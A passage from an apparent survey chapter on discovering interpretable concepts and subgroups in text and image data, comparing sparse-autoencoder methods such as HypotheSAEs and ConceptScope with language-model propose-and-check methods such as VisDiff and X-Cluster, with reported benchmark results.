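Clustering usually puts each item in exactly one group. A headline that asks a question about a shocking event then has to be grouped with either questions or shocking events, whereas an SAE can activate one feature for the question and another for the shock. In a rule search over such clusters, a rule that requires both cluster 3 and cluster 7 would match no items.

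Topic models do allow mixtures. The classic one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. It uses only word counts, so it misses the grammatical differences described earlier. SAEs work on representations, which may preserve these differences and which also exist for images.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that the two methods are closely related. They imagine that a document's representation D arises from a large number of small contributions. Each contribution belongs to one topic and adds a small amount of that topic's direction, and the sum also contains some Gaussian noise. Let the columns of W be the topic directions and let a hold the total strength of each topic. With suitable prior distributions, the most probable strengths for a given D are those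 that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j a_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0$$

The Gaussian noise, with variance σ², gives the squared error, and the prior on the total strength gives the penalty. Together they form the objective of an SAE that penalises the sum of its strengths. A similar argument applies to SAEs that keep only the k largest strengths.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that the strengths of different topics are independent given the document's mixture. An SAE's objective would be the right one for representations that arise this way, but real representations may not. Girrbach and Akata conclude that a dictionary feature is better understood as a theme that helps explain an item than as a separate mechanism inside the model.

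They also use the connection to extract topics. They associate each feature with a distribution over words, then merge similar features into as many topics as the analyst wants, without retraining the SAE. On both text and images, these topics were more coherent than those of strong competing methods and about as diverse. They used the topics to trace how the themes of Japanese woodblock prints changed between periods.

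### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

For texts, the most direct application to a target variable is HypotheSAEs, the method that Movva and colleagues developed. It trains its SAE on representations of whole texts, following *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which did so for 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. The method has three steps:

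1. Train an SAE on the representations, without the target. This gives a table with one row per text and one column per feature.
2. Predict the target from all the columns with a regression that penalises the size of the coefficients (the lasso). A strong enough penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the method adjusts it until the desired number of features, such as 20, remains.
3. Show a language model ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a property that only the first group has. Repeat this three times and keep the description that agrees best with the feature on 200 further texts.

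Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the target. Movva and colleagues prove that if a feature predicts the target and its description agrees with it closely enough, the description must predict the target too.

The evaluation used five datasets. Headlines contains pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy showed at random for the same article, and the target is which one drew more clicks per view. Yelp contains restaurant reviews with ratings from one to five stars. Congress contains speeches from 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party. Wiki (11,979 Wikipedia articles) and Bills (about 21,000 bills from the US Congress) have detailed topic labels that serve as known answers. For these two, the target is whether a text belongs to any of the five most common topics (fifteen in a harder version of Wiki), and the method has to recover those topics.

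The three competing methods also use language models. BERTopic clusters the representations and names the clusters. NLParam trains a network to predict the target and names its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples.

On Wiki and Bills, Movva and colleagues matched each hypothesis to a true topic and compared the texts that the two cover using F1. They also gave each pair a wording score of 1 if the hypothesis and topic had the same meaning, 0.5 if their meanings were related and 0 if they were different.

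| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, 5 topics: F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wiki, 5 topics: wording | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wiki, 15 topics: F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Wiki, 15 topics: wording | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bills: F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Bills: wording | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

HypotheSAEs came first everywhere except on the wording of the Bills topics, but even its best scores are far from perfect. On the five-topic version of Wiki, it found episodes of *The Simpsons* almost exactly, with an F1 of 0.92. For roads in the north-eastern United States it proposed New York State routes, which is too narrow, and for battles since 1800 it proposed historical battles, which is too broad. Its hypothesis about hurricanes and tropical storms got full marks for wording as a match for Atlantic tropical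 cyclones but an F1 of only 0.52, so a hypothesis can be worded well and still cover rather different texts from the real topic.

On the other three datasets, each method produced 20 hypotheses. A language model judged whether each held-out text had each property, and a regression predicted the target from all 20 judgements. A hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20).

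| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: significant | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Headlines: AUC | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Yelp: significant | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Yelp: R² | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Congress: significant | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Congress: AUC | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. HypotheSAEs lost on predictive performance only on Yelp, where HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in ratings (R²). But HypoGeniC's best predictors included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating.

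The hypotheses vary in usefulness. In the table below, separation is the mean of the target among texts with the property minus its mean among the other texts. For a rare property, this is almost the same as the deviation in the quality function.

| Dataset | Property | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | mentions being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| Headlines | asks the reader a direct question | −0.12 |
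| Congress | uses the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" | +0.30 (Republican) |
| Congress | discusses economic growth | +0.01 (Republican) |
| Congress | criticises tax breaks for the wealthy | −0.44 (Democratic) |
| Yelp | mentions plans to return or order again | +1.20 stars |
| Yelp | mentions food poisoning or its symptoms | −2.32 stars |

Subgroup discovery is meant to find results like food poisoning. Reviews that mention it have very low ratings, but it explains only 2% of the overall variation in ratings, presumably because few reviews mention it. The phrase about unanimous consent probably reflects the Republican majority in the chamber at the time. Economic growth was significant in the joint regression even though it hardly separates the parties by itself, so it would make a poor selector.

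The count of 45 also overstates the number of distinct ideas. Three of the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses overlap: that a review criticises the attitude of staff, that it complains about rude or unprofessional staff or management, and that it mentions rude or aggressive staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even slight differences between such properties can be significant. The evidence for new findings is stronger on Headlines. Five hypotheses from an earlier study that used language models predicted clicks with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five.

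HypotheSAEs is cheap because an SAE computes all its features in a single pass and the language model only names the selected ones. On the Congress dataset, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices. NLParam took about 15 hours and cost $69.92, and HypoGeniC took nearly 10 hours and cost $11.02, although both used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training excerpts. BERTopic took 3 minutes and cost $0.19. With one description per feature instead of the best of three, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 and found 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15.

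Movva and colleagues also measured which steps lost predictive information. On Headlines, the largest loss came from replacing the representations with SAE features, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. Larger SAEs did not help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to train on. On Yelp, most of the loss came from replacing features with yes-or-no judgements of their descriptions. On Congress, it came from using only 20 of the 4,096 features, so the dataset probably supports more than 20 useful hypotheses.

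Later work changes individual steps. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while controlling for variables the researcher names. For the speeches, an analyst could control for whether the speaker was managing the chamber's business. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) trains the SAE on a separate collection of texts, so the candidate concepts exist before the dataset of interest is analysed. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different language models. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 makes open offers of further help more often than GPT-5.

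### From patches to whole images

Many image models divide a picture into a grid of small squares called patches and compute a representation for each. An SAE trained on these representations gives every feature a strength at every patch. These strengths show where in the picture each feature is active, but a selector needs a single number for the whole image.

A feature's strength across an image can be summarised by its average or its maximum over all patches, and the two can rank concepts differently. Suppose an X-ray has 256 patches. A feature for pacemakers has a strength of 4 in three of them and 0 elsewhere, while a feature for haze has a strength of 0.5 everywhere. The averages are 0.05 for the pacemaker and 0.5 for the haze, but the maxima are 4 and 0.5. The average depends on both how strongly a concept appears and how much of the image it fills, so it can be close to zero for a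 small object. The maximum preserves small objects but is sensitive to isolated errors. If a feature were wrongly active on one patch in a thousand, independently of the others, about 23% of images would contain at least one such patch.

A third option is to train the SAE on a single representation of the whole image. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, did this with CLIP, the model trained on images together with text, to build classifiers that predict from named concepts. These classifiers averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 classification tasks, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original representations. The method uses a language model to give low scores to candidate concepts that describe shortcuts, such as the background, and then removes low-scoring candidates. Removing shortcuts makes sense when building a classifier, but someone looking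 for the causes of a model's errors should keep them.

### Finding bias in image datasets

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, looked for such shortcuts directly. They trained an SAE on CLIP's patch representations of ImageNet images and averaged each feature's strength over the patches. Their method then sorts the features into three types for each class. For sea turtles, the shell is a target concept, because it is needed to recognise the animal. A forest background is a context concept, because it can appear with a turtle but is not needed. A beach is a bias concept, a context concept that is unusually prominent in the class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

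To identify target concepts, the method covers the part of the image where a feature is active, then covers everything else instead, and checks how CLIP's score for the class changes. Suppose a photograph containing a shell and sand scores 0.30 when complete, 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. The shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and their average is 1.2. If the score is 0.29 without the sand and 0.15 with only the sand, the average for sand is 0.77. A feature counts as a target concept if its average over the class is well above that of the other features. Among the rest, a feature counts as a bias concept if its mean strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context features.

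As written, this last rule uses data from only one class at a time, so a feature that is strong in nearly all photographs, whatever they show, could count as a bias in every class. The quality function of subgroup discovery avoids this by comparing each group with the whole dataset.

Choi and Lim first checked whether the SAE's features track concepts. On six labelled datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions, they picked the best feature for each label and reached an average F1 of 0.72. When a language model inferred the labels from captions by two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, the scores were 0.58 and 0.43. The comparison favours the SAE because the researchers used labelled training images to choose each feature and its cut-off, while the caption method had no such help. The results show that the dictionary usually contains a suitable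 feature, but an analyst without labels would still have to find it. Scores were lowest for emotions (0.55) and textures (0.57), which the researchers attribute to the limits of CLIP's representations.

The main test of ConceptScope used datasets with known biases, where each class in the training data usually appears with a particular attribute, such as a background. For each class, the task was to retrieve ten test images showing an attribute that usually appears with a different class. On average, all ten were correct for Waterbirds and CelebA, as they were for two earlier methods, FACTS and ViG-Bias. On the three versions of a harder dataset, NICO++, 73% to 74% of the retrieved images were correct, compared with 60% to 67% for ViG-Bias. ConceptScope also does not need to analyze a trained classifier's errors, so it can reveal a bias in training data even if the test data contain no examples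 that would expose it.

In datasets without bias labels, Choi and Lim found that necklaces often appeared with mannequins, and that the class "bridegroom" was associated with East Asian settings. They split each class of ImageNet's validation images into four subgroups by whether the target and bias concepts were each stronger or weaker than that class's average in the training data. Across 34 image classifiers, accuracy was consistently highest when both concepts were strong and lowest when both were weak. These subgroups are conjunctions of two selectors, but the researchers fixed them in advance instead of searching for them.

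### Fish and butterflies

Scientific images are a harder test because the useful concepts may be small details that only a specialist would recognise. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on patch representations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They first tested the approach on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes in which people have outlined 150 classes, such as "person" and "toilet". They counted a class as found if at least one feature ranked patches of that class above others with an average precision of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

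| Method | Classes found | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.6% | 0.031 |
| Principal component analysis | 7.9% | 0.093 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 7.9% | 0.088 |
| Basic SAE | 26.4% | 0.224 |
| Matryoshka SAE with a top-k limit | 57.6% | 0.389 |

The clusters were reasonably coherent, since the 16 patches that best fitted a cluster matched its class slightly more often than those of the basic SAE. But few clusters covered a whole class. The choice of pretrained model mattered even more than the type of SAE. Replacing DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a model trained to match images with text, reduced the share of classes found by the best type of SAE from 57.6% to 9.2%.

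They then trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and looked for ten body parts that biologists had outlined in other photographs. Seven of the ten passed the same threshold. Parts that filled more patches were easier to find, which is a problem for research on rare or tiny structures.

The last experiment is the closest to subgroup discovery. The butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical where they live together, but specialists know small differences in their wing patterns. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images, took each feature's maximum over the patches, and ranked the features by how well they separated the two species in three pairs of look-alike subspecies. The score was

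$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5\rvert$$

so a feature that ranks the species correctly 95% of the time scores 0.9. The species label is the target variable here, and the search considers one feature at a time.

One of the researchers, an expert on these wing patterns, inspected the five highest-ranked features for each pair. In all three pairs, the top feature corresponded to a known diagnostic trait, as did 60% to 100% of the top five. The traits included the fringe of the hindwing and the position of a red patch on the forewing. For one feature, the *melpomene* image in which it was strongest turned out to be a mislabelled *erato*. The expert knew which traits to expect, and Beattie and colleagues stress that the experiments only rediscovered known traits.

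### The dispute over known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly at detecting concepts chosen in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on the representations of a language model, Gemma 2 9B, and others on the features of an SAE for the same model. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to pick the best of several methods for each question, then measured that method's performance on test data. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance, and they picked an SAE classifier for only 14 of the 113 questions.

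SAEs were expected to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but they gave no consistent benefit in any of these settings. SAE classifiers also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. "Mentions a living room" would therefore be the wrong name for this feature under the earlier requirement that a test should find the same property in new data.

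Some apparent successes of SAE classifiers depended on weak baselines. SAE classifiers that used only a text's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from all tokens.

A second large test, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), used synthetic texts for 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE did worse than four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the original representations and asking a language model directly. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues think the poor detection is unsurprising, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct a representation and loses some of the information in it.

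They reply that these tests supply the concept as an input, whereas discovery has to produce it. Logistic regression can detect happy tweets if somebody provides examples, but it cannot list the concepts that might explain clicks. Once an SAE has produced a candidate concept, such as surprise, a language model can check each headline for surprise directly, and the analyst no longer needs the SAE feature. If the candidate was wrong, this check should reveal it.

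The distinction is sound, and the results on headlines and butterflies support it. But Kantamneni and colleagues report two cases in which simple methods also revealed something unexpected. In a dataset of human- and AI-written texts, one SAE feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers found the same pattern with logistic regression by looking at the words on which it was most active. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both an SAE feature and logistic regression pointed to wrong labels.

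The SAE came first in both cases, and its feature did much better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that an ordinary classifier yields only one broad direction, while an SAE can separate several independent properties. Still, their examples show that discovery does not always require an SAE. The case for using one depends on how it compares with other discovery methods. The main comparison on texts comes from Movva and colleagues, two of whom are also the reply's lead authors.

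Poor detection also affects discovery, because a search ranks features before anyone names or checks them. Suppose 10% of headlines express shock, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The overall success rate is 24%, so a feature that selects exactly the shock headlines deviates from it by 36 percentage points. If a feature is instead active on the same number of headlines but only half of them express shock, its success rate is 40%, and the deviation falls to 16 points. The quality falls by more than half, and a less important concept with a better feature could easily rank higher. Although checking the named concepts can remove false suggestions, it cannot recover a concept that the search never selected.

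## Having a language model propose concepts in words

A language model can also state a concept in words first and then check it against the items. A concept such as "expresses surprise" is a predicate, meaning a property that is true or false of each item, so it can serve as a selector immediately, without anyone having to interpret a numbered column.

### Proposing and checking

The approach goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which starts with two collections of texts and looks for descriptions that fit one better than the other. Any yes-or-no target variable splits a dataset into two such collections, such as headlines that drew many clicks and headlines that drew few. To look for slices where a classifier often fails, an analyst can put the texts it misclassifies in one collection and the texts it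 classifies correctly in the other.

Their method has four steps:

1. Show GPT-3 five texts from each collection and have it complete a sentence about how the groups differ. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited the number of texts.
2. Repeat this with different texts until there are 60 candidate descriptions. Some prompts use only texts that a separate classifier assigned to their collection with high confidence, because these show the difference most clearly.
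3. Give a second model one text from each collection and ask whether the first has more of the property. Do this for 400 random pairs per candidate, in both orders, so that a preference for one position cancels out.
4. Rank the candidates by how often these judgements point to the right collection, and return the best five.

The researchers tested this on 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference. When a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 proposed descriptions without any checking, one of the five came close to the human description in 7% of cases. Checking the candidates raised this to 31%, training the proposer on examples raised it to 61%, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%. The results also revealed that several research groups had misunderstood a dataset they used to test whether models recognise subjective writing. The method described it as film reviews contrasted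 with plot summaries, which is how its creators had built it.

A description such as "is more positive" compares two texts, so it cannot be judged on a single item and fails the first of the six requirements. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore switched to predicates that apply to one text at a time. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that predicate h is true of text x. The validity of h is its average certainty in collection A minus its average in collection B:

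$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

Suppose A contains 500 successful headlines and B contains 500 unsuccessful ones, and every judgement is a clear yes or no.

| Predicate | True in A | True in B | Validity | Coverage | Target share | Quality (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expresses surprise | 60 | 20 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.750 | 0.020 |
| mentions a cat | 8 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
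| is in English | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 |
| asks the reader a question | 50 | 90 | −0.080 | 0.140 | 0.357 | −0.020 |

In every row, the quality is a quarter of the validity. In general, if a fraction p of all items belongs to A, the quality at α = 1 equals p(1 − p)V. Ranking predicates by validity is therefore the same as ranking subgroups by weighted relative accuracy, and both favour common properties over rare ones. For example, every headline about a cat succeeded, but that predicate ranks second, with a much lower score than the first.

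Zhong and colleagues generated 60 candidate predicates per problem, had a language model judge them, and discarded any whose difference between the collections had a p-value above 0.001. They used half of each collection to find predicates, and people checked those predicates on the other half.

They also told the proposer what the user wanted to know. In one test, they generated pairs of collections that differed in two ways, such as topic and language, but the user had asked about only one of them. Including the user's goal in the prompt made the system correct 12% more often.

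### From a direction to a wording

A list of separately ranked predicates may describe the same difference several times. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, instead fit a statistical model whose parameters include a whole set of predicates. In a blog post about this work, Zhong gives the example of predicting whether an image appeared after 2020 from predicates such as "contains a medical concept" and "depicts a war scene". With K predicates, each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false, the model is an ordinary logistic regression:

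$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = w_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + w_K\phi_K(x)$$

Fitting the weights is routine, but gradient descent cannot adjust a wording by a small amount. The method therefore temporarily replaces each predicate with a direction in the embedding space, which can change smoothly:

1. Gradient descent finds the directions that best explain the data.
2. For each direction, the method sorts a sample of texts by how far they lie along it. A language model reads the sorted list and proposes properties that become more common towards the end.
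3. The method keeps the five wordings that correlate best with the direction and chooses the one that makes the whole model fit best.
4. It then removes the least useful predicate, learns a new direction while the others stay fixed, and puts that into words. It repeats this ten times.

Suppose six texts have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 along a direction. If "is about sport" is true of the first three, its correlation with the direction is 0.98. If "is about football" is true only of the first, its correlation is 0.57, so the method would select the broader wording.

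Zhong and colleagues tested the method and simpler versions of it on data with known predicates. They scored each one by the average F1 between the learned and true predicates.

| Method | Clustering | Trends over time | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Learn directions, no later refinement | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Refine, but pick candidate wordings at random | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
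| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Both the directions and the refinement helped in all three settings, but the wording could still fail to match the intended category. In a set of encyclopedia articles, the closest match for the category "artist" was "music", with an F1 of only 0.37.

A practical test used the method, which the previous section called NLParam, to compare users' preferences between two language models, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus. In the results, Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on technical ones, which agreed with a manual analysis by the people who ran the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the method is slow and that some of its predicates are redundant.

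### Differences between sets of images

In 2024, Lisa Dunlap and colleagues applied the propose-and-check method to images in VisDiff, a system that describes how two sets of images differ. One model captions a sample of the images, a language model uses the captions to propose differences, and CLIP checks the proposals on the full sets. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so the similarity between an image and "a person wearing a hat" can be used in place of a judgement about whether the phrase fits the image.

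Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) present one of the strongest recent versions in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*. Street scenes contain too many objects to compare whole, so they crop out each pedestrian or vehicle with some of its surroundings. In each of three rounds, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL is given 20 crops from each set and proposes ten differences. A newer relative of CLIP then computes how similar each proposed difference is to the images in the full sets, and the proposal is scored by how well these similarities separate the two sets, measured by AUC.

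Current models accept many images at once, so the researchers also tried a single pass, where the model takes 100 images from each set and proposes and ranks the differences itself. The table gives the average score of the top-ranked answer. A match with the known difference scores 1, and a partial match scores 0.5.

| Method | Images from a web search | Driving images sorted by annotations | Driving images sorted by CLIP |
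|---|---|---|---|
| Propose from images, then check | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Propose from captions, then check | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Single pass | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The captions are no longer necessary, since proposing concepts directly from images works about as well. But the separate check still helps, especially when the sets contain images that do not fit their description.

The researchers then compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston without knowing the differences in advance. Annotations or outside statistics supported all of the top eight suggestions, five of which concerned construction work. An operator planning to move a fleet from Boston to Singapore could use this finding to test how well its cars recognise construction workers. Some of the differences were slight, with AUCs below 0.55.

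### Several ways of sorting one collection

The methods so far need two collections. X-Cluster, from *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), needs only one collection and uses no target variable. It proposes several criteria for sorting the images, such as activity, location and mood, and then sorts every image by each of them.

A vision-language model first captions every image. A language model reads the captions together, proposes criteria, and merges those that overlap. For each criterion, the vision-language model then describes every image again, mentioning only what is relevant to that criterion. The language model gives each description a provisional label, organizes the labels into coarse, medium and fine categories, and assigns each image to one category at each level. A photograph of a tennis match might be "outdoor",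 "recreation" and "tennis court" under the location criterion.

The result is the table with named columns that subgroup discovery initially lacked. Each photograph has a value for every criterion, so a search could combine "activity = skateboarding" with "mood = joyful".

The researchers built two test collections. COCO-4c has everyday photographs labelled with 64 activities, 19 locations, 20 moods and 6 times of day. Food-4c has dishes labelled by type, cuisine, course and diet. To test the proposed criteria, they asked people to list all the reasonable ways of sorting these and four older collections. Proposing criteria from captions recovered 32.2 percentage points more of the human criteria than proposing them from lists of tags, the next best method. Proposing them from grids of 64 images also did poorly, partly because shrinking the images lost detail.

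X-Cluster put an average of 61.8% of images in the right group across the six collections, with results ranging from 48.1% on Food-4c to 73.3% on playing cards. The best competing method averaged 62.0%, but the researchers had told it the correct criteria and the number of groups.

In an application close to subgroup discovery, Liu and colleagues sorted 4,100 photographs from Flickr into groups and compared the groups' view counts. Photographs with intense expressions were more popular than those with neutral expressions, although the latter were more common. They compared one criterion at a time and did not search for conjunctions of criteria.

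### Building a description by questions and checks

*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2026) describes what most images in a collection have in common. It repeats two phases, which the researchers call "guess what is in the set" and "look and keep".

Suppose the method has already established that a collection shows deserts. Its next question is what colours are visible in ten random images, and a language model condenses the answers into a guess, "gold". WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, supplies the broader terms "yellow" and "chromatic colour". The method then tests the three terms on the whole collection, starting with the broadest. It tests "yellow" by using CLIP to check whether each image is closer to yellow and its shades or to alternatives such as red and orange. It keeps the most specific term that fits at least 80% of the images,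 then moves on to another question, perhaps about the shade. When further questions stop producing accepted facts, the language model turns the facts into a paragraph.

Riccio and colleagues compared short versions of these descriptions with captions from four vision-language models, each used in several ways. On 116 groups of web images, ImageSet2Text had an average rank of 2.50 across seven quality measures, compared with 4.31 for the next best method. Its lead was narrower on 105 groups of paintings, with an average rank of 7.57 compared with 8.36. In a user study, participants rated the full descriptions 4.29 out of 5 for clarity and 3.76 for accuracy.

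In a small test on 15 pairs of image sets, the top answer scored 0.67 when the language model generated the alternatives and 0.77 when they came from WordNet, an external word list. Storing the accepted facts in a structured graph raised the score to 0.90. But WordNet also introduces errors, since it lists peaches and nectarines as alternatives even though CLIP can hardly distinguish them. The researchers estimate that such confusions affect about 2% of cases.

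The 80% threshold rules out most of the concepts that a subgroup search looks for. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a pacemaker, the description will not mention it. The method can still help compare two sets. When the researchers gave VisDiff the accepted facts instead of its usual captions, its score on the hardest pairs rose from 0.61 to 0.66.

### Rare concepts and longer prompts

When a language model proposes concepts in words, an analyst can read every candidate before any search begins. The approach needs no dictionary, so it is practical for collections too small to train an SAE on. The candidates can also be more general. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language-model method identified the use of tables to organise information, while an SAE method identified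 pipe and hyphen characters.

The main disadvantage is that a model cannot propose a concept from items it has not seen. If 1% of images show a concept, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 45% with three samples of 20 and to 63% with a single prompt of 100 images. Some important concepts are much rarer. Truetsch and colleagues point out that only 42 of 784,444 vehicles in one driving dataset are ambulances, so a random sample would need about 13,000 vehicles for a 50% chance of including one.

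They tested this limit by adding unrelated images to both sets. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until half the images were unrelated, then fell quickly, and no method was reliable for very rare differences. The single-pass method got worse fastest, although it was given more images in one prompt.

In another test, the researchers completely shuffled the two sets together so that no difference remained, but the single pass still returned the original difference in 35% of cases. Presumably it detected two kinds of image and assigned one to each set. Checking all the images would show that both kinds are equally common in the two sets.

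Longer prompts have therefore helped less than one might expect. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* gives further evidence from experiments on summaries of bills in the US Congress. Increasing the number of texts per collection from 25 to 100 did not consistently improve the results, and neither did replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The direct prompts did especially badly when the two collections also differed in a more obvious way. With 100 texts per collection, the similarity between the proposed and true differences fell from about 0.3 to below 0.1 as an irrelevant difference in subject grew.

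Having a model read every item separately is more promising. X-Cluster does this with captions, and Kempf and colleagues had a language model list the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then clustered the lists. A rare concept at least gets into the model's notes this way, although it can still be lost when the model summarises them. The notes may also be too long for one prompt. A similar procedure in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* had to summarise its notes in batches of 100 prompts.

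### The cost of judging every item

A person or model has to judge every predicate on every item, so 60 predicates and 20,000 texts require 1.2 million judgements. CLIP avoids most of this work for images because it needs only one embedding per image and one per predicate. Riccio and colleagues estimate that embedding a million images would take about 23 hours on one graphics card, after which each check would take less than a tenth of a second.

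Cheaper models have eased this limit more than any other. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation*, the researchers ran an open model on two of their own graphics cards instead of paying for GPT-4o-mini. The two models agreed on 95.3% of 600 judgements. Both models could be wrong where they agree, but *GPT as a measurement tool*, by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, found GPT's judgements generally indistinguishable from those of human evaluators across more than 1,000 tasks. (Asirvatham works at OpenAI, which makes GPT.) A model that does well on average can still judge a particular predicate badly, so an analyst should check a sample by hand.

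### Familiar concepts and restated targets

A language model tends to propose what people commonly write about and can miss details that only specialists would notice. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 57 pairs of chest X-ray collections whose differences radiologists had confirmed. VisDiff, which uses general-purpose models, ranked the right difference first in only 2% of cases.

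Captions from a model trained on chest X-rays raised this to 10%, and replacing CLIP with a medical equivalent raised it to 29%. The medical captions increased how often the right difference appeared among the suggestions, from 29% of cases to 78%. But CLIP often failed to rank that difference first, which the medical equivalent did more often.

Shen and colleagues then gave the proposer the images as well as the captions, returned its best suggestions to it for another round, and let it zoom in on relevant parts of the images. These changes and better prompts brought the score to 47%, though it was only 23% on the hardest pairs. Specialist models help where they exist, but they bring in the concepts of their specialty, so a wing pattern or shadow that no expert has described may still go unmentioned. A direction learned from the data has an advantage here because it can pick out images with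 something in common before anyone has words for it.

A predicate can also be so close to the target variable that it explains nothing. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, which compares essays with high and low scores, "achieves higher scores" has perfect validity but gives no information about the writing. They had people or a language model rate each predicate's relevance to the user's goal, with 2 for relevant, 1 for indirectly relevant and 0 for irrelevant. For a question about writing style, "writes in first person" would get 2 and "argues for abortion" would get 0.

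The essay example is easy to reject because a score is not visible in the essay's text. The previous section's predicate about disappointed diners is harder to reject because a reader can see the disappointment in a review. Longer prompts and more efficient judging don't help with this. X-Cluster reduces the risk of such predicates by proposing its criteria without access to the target, although "mood" would still be a poor explanation if the target were whether people in a photograph look happy.

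## Turning candidate concepts into selectors and searching for subgroups

Every way of obtaining candidate concepts again produces a table, with one row per item and one column per candidate. Predicates are already selectors, but most other columns contain scores, such as the strength of a dictionary feature, the value of a latent variable or the similarity between an image and a phrase. An analyst has to choose a cut-off to turn a score for "expresses surprise" into a selector, just as "age under 30" uses a cut-off of 30 for age.

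### From a degree to a yes or no

Take 10,000 invented headlines, of which 5,000 succeeded. An SAE feature for surprise is active on 400 of them.

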